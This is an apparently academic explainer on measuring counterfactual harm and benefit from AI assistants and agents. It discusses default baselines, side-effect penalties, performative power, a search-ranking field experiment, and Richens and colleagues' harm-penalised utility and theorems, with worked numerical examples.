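If the default is to leave users alone, showing evidence harms nobody and giving verdicts harms 10% of users. If the default is to give verdicts, giving verdicts harms nobody and showing evidence harms 16% of users. A company could therefore make either product look harmless by choosing a suitable default, for example by declaring its current product to be the default.

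Changing the default doesn't change how policies rank on average accuracy, because it adds or subtracts the same amount for every policy. Evidence and verdicts are tied under all three defaults, and both beat leaving users alone by 30 points. The default does matter for measures that count losses separately from gains, such as harm.

We could avoid choosing a default policy by comparing each user's outcome with the best she could have had under any available action. Richens and colleagues reject this as a general measure. In the yes/no example, it would imply that showing evidence harms 16% of users, because a verdict would have given them the right answer, even though none of them would have done better alone. We don't usually call a medicine harmful because another medicine would have worked better for that patient.

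A second alternative is to set a default level of utility rather than a default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) do this in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where harm requires, among other things, that the person ends up below that level. Their definition is open to the same worry, because someone has to choose the level, and they write that the verdict depends "very much on the choice of utility function and default value".

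It seems right that no formula can settle what an agent owes its user, so a harm figure means little unless its default is stated. A company measuring its own product could reasonably choose the default before seeing the results, and also report figures for two or three others. For an assistant that gives verdicts, a reader would learn more from "10% compared with no assistant, 16% compared with showing evidence" than from either number alone.

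### Comparing a default with itself

The diagonal entries of the table are zero because a fixed default always causes zero harm compared with itself, as Richens and colleagues prove. For any setting of the noise terms, the context is the same in the actual and imagined worlds, so a default that depends only on the context selects the same action in both. The same action with the same noise produces the same outcome, so the difference in utility is zero. The average over the noise is therefore also zero.

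Critics have taken this to mean that the measure treats the default as harmless. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that if the default is the standard treatment, a patient whom that treatment unintentionally hurts counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. Treatment 2 has zero harm compared with treatment 2 and non-zero harm compared with no treatment, and neither figure implies that the treatment is morally acceptable.

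The proof doesn't automatically carry over to a default that acts at random. Suppose an assistant flips a fair coin for each user, giving a verdict on heads and no help on tails. We use this policy as the default and compare it with itself. If the imagined world has a fresh flip, there are four equally likely combinations:

- verdict in both worlds, with no harm;
- no help in both worlds, with no harm;
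- a verdict in the actual world and no help in the imagined one, where 10% of users lose a right answer;
- no help in the actual world and a verdict in the imagined one, where 40% of users miss a right answer.

The total is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125. The policy appears to harm one user in eight compared with itself. If both worlds use the same flip, the two actions always match and the harm is zero.

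In the SCM, the coin is the decision's noise term. Keeping that term fixed gives the shared flip only if the two policies respond to the coin in the same way. We could write the default so that it gives a verdict on tails and no help on heads. It would still give verdicts to a random half of users, and no experiment could distinguish it from the original. But the two worlds would always differ, and the harm would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. So the same pair of behaviours can score 0, 0.125 or 0.25, depending on how the modeller connects their randomness. The average effect on accuracy is zero in all three versions.

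Richens and colleagues note that their definitions extend to random defaults if we replace the hard intervention with a soft one. The modeller still has to decide whether the two worlds share the randomness. This matters for chatbots that choose their words partly at random, since the same system can answer the same question differently. Sharing the randomness seems better if we want to know what difference a new policy makes, because an unchanged system then has no effect. To find out whether a user was unlucky in the answer she got, we should instead draw a new answer from the same system.

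Two different systems may have no natural way to share randomness. We can use fresh draws instead, but then some of the measured harm will come from chance. It helps to know how much harm we would measure if we compared the default with a fresh run of itself, which is 0.125 in this example.

### Repeated interaction

When an agent acts many times, we have to decide when the default policy starts to replace the agent's actions in the comparison. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two options. In "initial mode", the default runs from the beginning, so after ten steps we compare the actual state with the state that ten steps of the default would have produced. In "stepwise mode", the default replaces only the agent's latest action, so the comparison starts from the state that the agent's earlier actions produced.

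Suppose a user's opinion starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. An assistant sends ten replies, each raising it by 0.1, while the default replies would not have changed it. The effect is 0.1 for each reply in stepwise mode and 1.0 after ten replies in initial mode. A developer who checked only whether any single reply moved opinions by more than 0.2 would miss the cumulative shift.

Adding up the steps gives the right total here only because each shift lasts. If half of the accumulated shift faded before each new reply, every reply would still have a stepwise effect of 0.1 and the steps would still add up to 1.0, but the user would end up only 0.2 above where she started. If the accumulated shift instead grew by a tenth at each step, perhaps because she sought out views like her new ones, she would end up 1.59 above.

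We can fix the sum by following each reply's effect to the end of the conversation. Let V_k be the user's final opinion if the assistant sends its first k actual replies and the default then takes over. With the same noise terms throughout,

V₁₀ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₁₀ − V₉).

The left side is the effect in initial mode. Each bracket on the right is the effect on her final opinion of one more actual reply, followed by default replies. In the earlier example, where opening advice raises trust, the step-by-step harm measure missed a loss. This method attributes all of that loss to the advice.

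If we count only losses, the step-by-step harms no longer add up to the harm of the whole conversation. If one reply leaves the user 1 unit worse off and a later reply restores that unit, the step-by-step harms add up to 1, even though the conversation as a whole leaves her no worse off.

### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers have studied these choices most closely in work on side effects, which are unnecessary changes that an agent makes while carrying out a task. A robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room is a typical example. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

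r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here, r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state that results from the agent's action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Since the agent learns to reduce this penalty, a badly chosen baseline changes its behaviour as well as the measurement.

| Baseline | Comparison | Incentive it can create |
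|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was when the agent started | prevent changes that others cause |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped its last action | ignore effects that appear later |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer return to the starting state. With this baseline, agents penalised for losing access to possible states or rewards learned to take the dish away, which the researchers call interference. Agents with either of the inaction baselines left the dish alone. By analogy, an assistant penalised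 for any change in a user's opinions since their first conversation would have a reason to keep her from reading the news.

The inaction baseline failed in a second environment, where the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that will otherwise fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break. Under five of the eight distance measures tested, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have if the agent had done nothing. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 for good behaviour in this environment, so the penalty caused the problem, which is called offsetting. An assistant that corrected a user's false belief could have a similar incentive. The user would still hold the belief if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant could reduce its penalty by talking her back into it.

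With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent did neither. It gets a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from each action if the agent did nothing afterwards, which they call an inaction rollout.

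Rollouts don't solve every case. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open a door to leave a house for the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised then, whether or not it later closes the door. From that point the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door earns the agent nothing. If the default runs from the start instead, the outcome is compared with one in which the door never opened, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default from the start.

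Krakovna and colleagues also give a precise test for interference, which removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effects term. If the agent could still do better by departing from the default policy, the term creates an incentive to interfere. Their own method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They prove that it passes this test in deterministic environments, provided that it ignores tasks the default would have made impossible anyway. In the sushi restaurant, the version without a default interfered once per episode, and the version with one never did. Both versions avoided side effects in the other environments. The default in this method stands for what would happen anyway, which may be bad, and they leave open how to choose it.

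The 2018 and 2020 recommendations conflict, since running the default from the start brings back the incentive to offset. Naiff and Goel argue that some offsetting is welcome, such as closing a door behind you, and suggest running the default over a limited window as a compromise. Effects that appear after the window would still go unpenalized. They also note that stopping partway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. If an assistant has talked a user through half the steps for resetting her router, a default of silence from that point on makes any further help look valuable, even if she would have been better off leaving the router alone.

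Offsetting a change becomes more dangerous as time passes, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. If an assistant persuaded a user to change careers five years ago, a default that starts at their first conversation would still have her in her old job. Moving her back towards that default would mean undoing five years of her own choices.

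## Measuring how much an action changed, helped or harmed the user

Once we have chosen a default, a full causal model gives two outcomes for each user, the one she got and the one she would have got under the default. Some measures compare these outcomes only by how much they differ. Measuring harm and benefit also requires a utility function, because they depend on which outcomes the user prefers.

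### Measures that need no utility function

The average effect of an action a, compared with a default ā, is

E[Yₐ] − E[Y_ā].

In the yes/no example, showing evidence and giving a verdict each have an average effect of 0.3 on accuracy. Statisticians call the average effect within each context x the conditional average treatment effect. Richens and colleagues note that it is a standard objective for choosing between medical treatments.

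An action's effect can be measured without deciding whether the outcome is good or bad for anyone. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) consider an auditor who wants to know how a video platform's recommendations affect what people watch. The action is how many videos of each category the platform recommends to a user in one week, and the outcome is how many hours of each category she watches the next week. The effect is the difference in expected viewing between two mixes of recommendations.

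Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose all users start with an opinion of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and an assistant moves half of them to 3 and the other half to 7. The average effect is zero, but we can detect the change by measuring the distance between the distributions of opinions before and after. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 2, because every opinion has to move by 2.

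*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a method for testing whether predictions influence the outcomes they predict, which can happen in lending, palliative care and recommender systems. The method compares the outcomes of groups that received different predictions, and detects an influence if the distributions of outcomes differ significantly. The method can miss a real influence if there are too few interventions.

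Even with unlimited data, outcome distributions don't show which users changed. Suppose half of the users start at 3 and half at 7, and the assistant moves each user to the other value. The distance between the distributions is zero, although every user has moved by 4. To detect these changes, we need the share of users whose outcome changed, P(Yₐ ≠ Y_ā). Showing evidence changes 30% of users' answers, all from wrong to right. Giving a verdict changes 50% of them, 40% from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, so both actions raise the share of right answers by 30 percentage points.

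The contrast is sharper if a company updates its assistant from showing evidence to giving verdicts. Accuracy stays at 80%, so the average effect and the distance between the distributions are both zero. Yet 32% of users' answers change, half of them for the worse. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same problem in A/B tests, where companies try two versions of a product on different users. If half of the users shown each version click, the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa. Kallus therefore argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

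### Performative power

The measures above compare two given policies. A regulator may instead want to know how far a platform could move its users if it changed what it does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over the users u and the supremum over the actions f in a set F. The symbols have these meanings:

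- F contains the actions open to the firm, such as the algorithms it could deploy;
- N is the number of users;
- z(u) is the data we care about for user u under the firm's present behaviour, such as how long she spends watching radical content;
- z_f(u) is the potential outcome for the same user if the firm took action f;
- dist measures how far apart the two are;
- E averages over any chance in the outcomes;
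- sup picks out the largest value that the actions in F can reach or approach.

The default is the firm's present behaviour, and the firm's power is the largest effect that any alternative would have. Distances are never negative, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose an assistant currently leaves users alone, and its developer could make it either show everyone evidence or give everyone a verdict. If the distance is 1 when a user's answer changes and 0 when it doesn't, showing evidence scores 0.3 and giving a verdict scores 0.5, so the performative power is 0.5. If the assistant could also see each user's noise terms and choose whichever option would change her answer, it could turn 10% of users from right to wrong and 46% from wrong to right, raising the performative power to 0.56.

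Hardt and colleagues prove a related result for a firm that accepts or rejects people who can adapt to get accepted, as when video makers change the length of their videos to rank higher. The firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. Its power also depends on people's alternatives, because people in this model adapt only as far as the service's advantage over their best alternative makes worthwhile. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. If assistants are similar in this respect, a company's power over its users would depend heavily on how easily they could switch to a rival.

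A firm with a lot of performative power may predict better by steering users towards behaviour that is easier to predict, while a firm with little can't do much better than fit its predictions to the data it already has. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce the firm's prediction loss by at most 4LP, where L is how fast that loss can change as the data change. This limits one incentive in the earlier recommender example, where stirring up a reader's emotions might make her clicks more predictable.

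Finding the supremum would mean trying every possible action, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues take one from Narayanan and Kalyanam's 2015 study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that we can also use the measure to quantify the effect of something a platform has already done.

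Performative power measures how much a platform could change its users, whether the change helps or harms them. A platform would score highly if it could persuade everyone to take up exercise or to give it up. Hardt and colleagues regard a high score as a reason to investigate further. To draw conclusions about harm, the investigator would have to choose outcomes that matter to users and a distance measure that reflects users' utility.

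### A field experiment on online search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applies the definition by measuring how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. The question comes from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

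The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the page on the user's own computer. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the results, picked an arrangement at random, applied it and showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. One of the seven arrangements left the page unmodified. Three swapped two of the top three results, and the other three hid adverts or shopping boxes, with one of these also making a swap. If a participant repeated a search, she got the same arrangement.

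From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining the study. The table shows what share of its traffic the first ordinary Google result lost.

| Change | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
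| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Adverts and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, adverts and shopping box added | 66% |

Moving down one place cut the result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving down two places lowered it by 27 percentage points. The rows with shopping boxes cover only searches on which Google would normally show one, and those searches produced 3.2% of the clicks.

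These figures are lower bounds on Google's power for two reasons. Google could rearrange its results much more drastically than the extension did. The figures are also net changes, so anyone who clicked on a result only because it had moved down would cancel out someone who stopped clicking on it.

The participants may not be typical searchers, because the researchers recruited them personally or by email, and the Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. However, the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK. The analysis also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how people respond to their later searches. The researchers kept the changes small partly to make such effects less likely, since an earlier Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week when users reacted to the worse results.

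We can't tell from the experiment whether the searchers were better or worse off. If the second result was just as useful as the first, a searcher who clicked on it instead lost nothing, even though the first website lost a visitor. Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results got there, which is some evidence that Google's order matched relevance better than the alternatives did, although a searcher can click on a result without finding what she wanted.

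### Defining counterfactual harm and benefit

To say whether a change was good for the user, we need her utility function. Suppose the agent took action a in context x, and the outcome was y. Richens and colleagues define the harm that the action caused, compared with the default ā, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

and the benefit as

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y\*)}.

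Both sums run over the possible values of y\*, the outcome the user might have had under the default. U(a, x, y) is the utility she actually got, and U(ā, x, y\*) is the utility she would have got with outcome y\*. The term max{0, …} replaces negative differences with zero, so harm counts only the cases where she would have been better off under the default, and benefit counts only those where she would have been worse off.

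P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action ā would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. We compute it by abduction, action and prediction, as described earlier. It is the only part of the formulas that requires a full SCM.

Before the agent acts, we don't know the outcome, so we average over the outcomes it might have. The expected harm is

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) h(a, x, y), summed over y,

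and the expected benefit has the same form, with b in place of h.

### Harm and benefit in the assistant example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, and the default is to leave her alone. Harm is then the probability that the assistant's action left her with a wrong answer when she would have had a right one if left alone, and benefit is the probability of the reverse.

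If she saw evidence and still got the answer wrong, she would also have been wrong alone, so the harm is 0. If she got it right, no default could have left her better off, so the harm is also 0. The benefit when she gets it right is the probability that she would have been wrong alone, which is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Since she is right 80% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

If the user followed a wrong verdict, she would have had a 0.5 chance of being right without it, so the harm is 0.5. Verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the verdict was right, she would have had a 0.5 chance of being wrong without it, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

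| | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of answers changed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harm, if the answer was wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| Benefit, if the answer was right | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The harm of 0.5 reflects our uncertainty about the user. In this model, each user who followed a wrong verdict either lost a right answer or lost nothing, and we can't tell which.

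Here the expected harm equals the share of users harmed, but only because every loss has size 1. Suppose the user would rather work out an answer than be told it, so that receiving a verdict costs her 0.1 whatever the outcome. There are then four cases:

- right alone and right with the verdict (probability 0.4), where she loses 0.1;
- right alone and wrong with the verdict (0.1), where she loses 1.1;
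- wrong alone and wrong with the verdict (0.1), where she loses 0.1;
- wrong alone and right with the verdict (0.4), where she gains 0.9.

Verdicts now harm 60% of users, most of them slightly. The expected harm is 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.16, and the expected benefit is 0.36. Counting changed answers would miss five of every six harmed users, because their answers would have been the same without the assistant.

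Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, start instead from a person who answered alone, and ask whether she would have done worse with an AI system's help. They prefer this version because it lets them estimate the harm a system would cause without deploying it and perhaps harming people. In our example, a verdict would have misled a user who was right alone with probability 0.2. Half of all users are right alone, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as before. The two versions give individual users different figures, but their averages are the same because both count people who are right alone and wrong with help.

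Straitouri and colleagues study systems that help people label noisy pictures by making them choose from a shortlist of labels. A shortlist makes the task easier, but if it omits the right label, someone who would have chosen correctly from the full list will get it wrong. In data from 145 people who had labelled pictures without help, every system that shortened the list would have caused some harm. The systems with the highest estimated accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. Data from 2,751 people who used shortlists showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. The harm figures assume that a shortlist containing the right label never leads someone to a mistake they would have avoided with the full list. This assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it because it is about individual counterfactuals.

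### Benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility

Evidence has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and a verdict has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 in both cases, which is also the average effect. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

The proof is short. For any number d, max{0, d} − max{0, −d} = d. Let d be the user's gain for one pair of outcomes, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y\*). Benefit counts max{0, d} and harm counts max{0, −d}, so subtracting one from the other leaves d. Averaging over all pairs of outcomes gives

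E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y, Y_ā = y\* | a, x) [U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y\*)].

The first utility depends only on y and the second only on y\*, so we can average them separately:

Σ P(y | a, x) U(a, x, y) − Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | x) U(ā, x, y\*).

In the second sum, we can drop a from the condition because we assume there are no hidden common causes. For the same reason, P(Y_ā = y\* | x) equals P(y\* | ā, x). The two sums are therefore the expected utilities of a and ā, which completes the proof.

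An agent maximising the user's expected utility is therefore indifferent between two actions if one has K more expected harm than the other and also K more expected benefit. Evidence and verdicts are an example, with K = 0.1.

If verdicts were right 81% of the time instead of 80%, the tie would break and the agent would give verdicts to everyone. The expected benefit would be 0.405 and the expected harm 0.095. Compared with showing evidence, giving verdicts would produce one more right answer per 100 users, but it would mislead 9.5 of every 100 users, all of whom would have been right alone.

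Richens and colleagues say that doctors faced with the medical version of this choice systematically prefer the treatment that never kills a patient who would have recovered untreated. But a user who knows nothing about her own noise terms has an 80% chance of a right answer with either evidence or a verdict, so she has no reason to prefer evidence if all she wants is a right answer. The case for treating the two differently seems to rest on responsibility. Users who get the answer wrong after seeing evidence would have got it wrong anyway, whereas the assistant causes half of the wrong answers that follow a verdict. A designer who finds this persuasive can give harm more weight than benefit in the agent's objective.

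### Why averages cannot separate the two kinds of help

Let q be the probability that a user would be right both alone and with help. Half of users are right alone, so those who lose a right answer make up 0.5 − q of the total. Similarly, 80% are right with help, so those who gain one make up 0.8 − q. Thus

harm = 0.5 − q and benefit = 0.8 − q.

The value of q is 0.5 for evidence and 0.4 for a verdict. This is the only difference between them that matters here, and it cancels out when we subtract harm from benefit. We can't determine q from the success rates either, because we see only one of each user's potential outcomes.

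*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) generalizes this point. If a loss depends on both of a person's potential outcomes, we generally can't compute its average from data, even without hidden confounding. We can if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. The average effect has this form, but harm doesn't because, for answers that are either right or wrong, it is the average of Y_ā(1 − Yₐ), which multiplies the two outcomes.

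An exception arises when outcomes take only two values and we can assume that help never makes anyone worse off. Every such loss then reduces to a sum of separate terms. In our example, this assumption makes the harm zero and the benefit equal to the average effect, which is what happens with evidence. But this assumption is usually what we want to test. Without it, data can put limits on the harm but seldom determine its exact amount.

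Averages within groups are more informative if the groups predict who would be right alone. If we knew this for every user, we would see that showing evidence has an average effect of 0 on those who would be right alone and +0.6 on the others. Showing verdicts would have average effects of −0.2 and +0.8, so the harm to the first group would be obvious.

Real context variables, such as whether a user sounds unsure, predict this less well, and gains and losses can still cancel within each group. In the earlier example, the assistant's verdicts had no average effect on confident users. But if those users' errors were independent of the assistant's, 16% of them lost a right answer and another 16% gained one.

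## Making an agent avoid harm to its user

To make an agent give harm more weight than benefit, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the user's utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

They call V the harm-penalised utility. Here h is the counterfactual harm of action a compared with the default ā, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. Since benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility, the expected value of V is

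E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x].

An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm. With λ = 2, it needs three units of expected benefit to justify each unit of expected harm. A negative λ would make it seek harm.

In the yes/no example, showing evidence harms nobody, so its expected V is 0.8 whatever λ is. Verdicts are also right 80% of the time but have an expected harm of 0.1, so their expected V is 0.8 − 0.1λ, and showing evidence scores higher for any positive λ. The assistant would still switch to verdicts if their accuracy rose above 87% for λ = 1, or above 97% for λ = 10.

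Harm aversion does not make users worse off here because the assistant can show evidence instead of giving a verdict. If it could only give a verdict or stay out, staying out would have an expected V of 0.5. An assistant with λ above 3 would then stay out, and its users would be right 50% of the time instead of 80%.

### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues compare harm aversion with the usual financial approach of penalising variance. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return Y with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

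- multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, so that she gets KY;
- make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain;
- cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

Alice's utility is the money she receives, and the default is to leave her investment alone (K = 1).

Scaling up harms Alice only when the return is negative, which happens 16% of the time. If she would have lost $100, scaling by 20 makes her lose $2,000. For each unit that K rises above 1, the expected harm is

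E[max{0, −Y}] = 100 × [φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1))] = 100 × (0.2420 − 0.1587) = $8.33,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Scaling down harms her when the return is positive, and E[max{0, Y}] = 100 + 8.33 = $108.33.

| Option | Expected return ($) | Variance | Expected harm ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale by K ≥ 1 | 100K | 10,000K² | 8.33(K − 1) |
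| Scale by K < 1 | 100K | 10,000K² | 108.33(1 − K) |
| Add $10 | 110 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 50.69 |

Two of these figures differ from those Richens and colleagues print. For scaling below 1, they give 59.937, the result of subtracting two terms (84.13 and 24.20) that should be added to give 108.33. For cancelling, their formula gives the expected benefit, 30.69, instead of the harm. Neither error changes any agent's choice.

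An agent that maximises the expected return scales by 20. Alice can expect $2,000, with an expected harm of $158.30.

A variance-averse agent maximises a score equal to the expected return minus β times the variance. If β is below 0.00025, it also scales by 20. Above that, its best K is 1/(200β), which gives a score of 1/(4β). Cancelling scores 80, so the agent switches to cancelling at β = 0.003125, where its best K is still 1.6. It therefore goes straight from increasing Alice's investment to cancelling it, although Richens and colleagues write that it may reduce the investment.

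The variance-averse agent never makes the clever trade, even though the trade leaves Alice better off in every case. The trade scores 110 − 10,000β, which beats cancelling only if β is below 0.003, and beats the best scaling only if β is above about 0.0032. The agent penalises the trade for the variance of Alice's original investment, which she would have faced anyway. If the agent couldn't cancel, it would make the trade for any β between about 0.0032 and 0.0078.

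A harm-averse agent maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. The trade scores 110 for every λ, and scaling by 20 scores 2,000 − 158.30λ. The agent therefore scales by 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and makes the trade when λ is above that. It never cancels or scales down, because both options have a lower expected return than the trade and also cause harm.

This agent can tell its own effects apart from the market's, but it isn't cautious. With λ = 10, it still takes a gamble with a standard deviation of $2,000. If Alice dislikes large losses, her utility function has to reflect that, since the harm penalty only changes how much weight harm gets relative to benefit.

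In this example, the assistant can also look up what Alice's original investment would have returned, as long as her trades don't move the market. Assistants that answer questions or recommend treatments don't have this advantage.

### Why a fixed reward function isn't enough

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by choosing a suitable reward. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and outcome. J can be the user's utility, an ordinary machine learning reward or a model of human feedback.

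An action is strictly harmful if some other action gives the user at least as much expected utility with strictly less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it by taking a strictly harmful action. Giving verdicts is strictly harmful when the assistant could show evidence instead. Scaling Alice's investment by 20 is not strictly harmful, because no other option has as high an expected return.

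They then ask whether an objective stays safe when the outcome's noise distribution changes, or when the function that determines the outcome does. The agent may retrain after the change, but with the same objective. Two of the theorems require the user's utility to be "outcome dependent" for a set of actions, which means that the best outcome under each action is better for her than the worst outcome under any other. This condition would fail for a user who hated verdicts so much that she would rather be wrong without one than right with one.

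- **Theorem 2.** For any utility function, environment and default action, the expected harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful if λ is positive.
- **Theorem 3.** If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, there is a change after which maximising her expected utility is strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If her utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a change after which maximising it is strictly harmful.

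Theorem 2 follows almost immediately from the definitions. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher expected V, so the agent would have chosen it.

The proof of Theorem 3 constructs an environment in which the default and another action have the same expected utility, but only the other action causes harm. An agent maximising the user's utility is indifferent between them, so it may choose the harmful one. The theorem covers only ties like this one. If a single action has the highest expected utility, it can't be strictly harmful, however much harm it causes.

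For Theorem 4, Richens and colleagues construct two environments in which each action has the same outcome statistics, but one action causes more harm in one environment than in the other. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two kinds of help, options 1 and 2, and users are right 50% of the time with either option or with no help. With option 2, whether a user is right is independent of whether she would be right alone, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows how option 1 works in each of two possible environments.

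| Alone | With option 1 | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| right | wrong | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| wrong | right | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Option 1 has an expected harm of 0.10 in environment A and 0.40 in environment B. The agent should therefore choose option 1 in A and option 2 in B. But the expected value of J depends only on how often each outcome follows each action, and these frequencies are the same in both environments. The agent therefore makes a strictly harmful choice in B if expected J is higher for option 1, and in A if it is higher for option 2. If the two are equal, the agent may make a strictly harmful choice in either environment.

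In this example, option 2's harm lies between option 1's two values. If the two options start with different amounts of harm, Richens and colleagues replace the more harmful one with a random choice between it and the default, setting the probabilities so that the amounts match. Such probabilities always exist because the default causes no harm compared with itself. They then vary the harm of option 1 up and down as before.

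The proof works only if the agent chooses between two options, neither of which is the default. If the default is always available, an objective that rewards only the default is factual and is never strictly harmful, because the default's harm is zero. An agent with this objective would be useless if the default were to stay silent, so this exception doesn't help a designer much. But because of it, the theorem covers every factual objective only if we restrict the agent's options as the proof does.

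### What the harm-averse agent has to know

The proof also reveals a problem with the harm-penalised utility. If environments A and B produce the same outcome statistics, no learner can use those statistics to tell them apart, whatever its objective. A harm-averse agent that believes it is in A will choose option 1. If the environment then changes to B, the agent's outcome data won't show the change, and retraining on more of the same data won't help. The agent will keep choosing option 1, which is more harmful in B, because it still calculates that option 1 is safer.

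Theorem 2 avoids this problem by evaluating V with the true causal model of each environment. The comparison with factual objectives is therefore uneven, since only the harm-averse agent is told about the change in the model. The theorems show that avoiding needless harm requires causal knowledge that outcome statistics don't contain. A counterfactual objective lets the agent use that knowledge, but the agent must get it from another source.

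The knowledge might come from understanding the mechanism. For example, if doctors know that a drug kills patients only through an allergic reaction, they can infer that patients who died of the reaction might have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues imagine a health assistant whose reward includes feedback from clinicians, who penalise harmful treatments. They point out that some change in the environment would make this assistant strictly harmful. The theorem doesn't quantify how likely such a change is or how much harm it would cause. It also assumes a fixed reward function, whereas clinicians who learned about the change from other sources could revise their ratings and so add new causal knowledge to the reward.

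When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. The agent then never accepts a worse ratio of benefit to harm than λ allows, but it can be too cautious. In the yes/no example, 20% of users are wrong with either kind of help, so the harm could be as high as 0.2 for both. An assistant with λ above 1.5 would leave users alone, even though showing them evidence harms nobody. With a lower λ, it would be indifferent between evidence and verdicts, so it might choose verdicts, which do harm some users.

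### Choosing a drug dose

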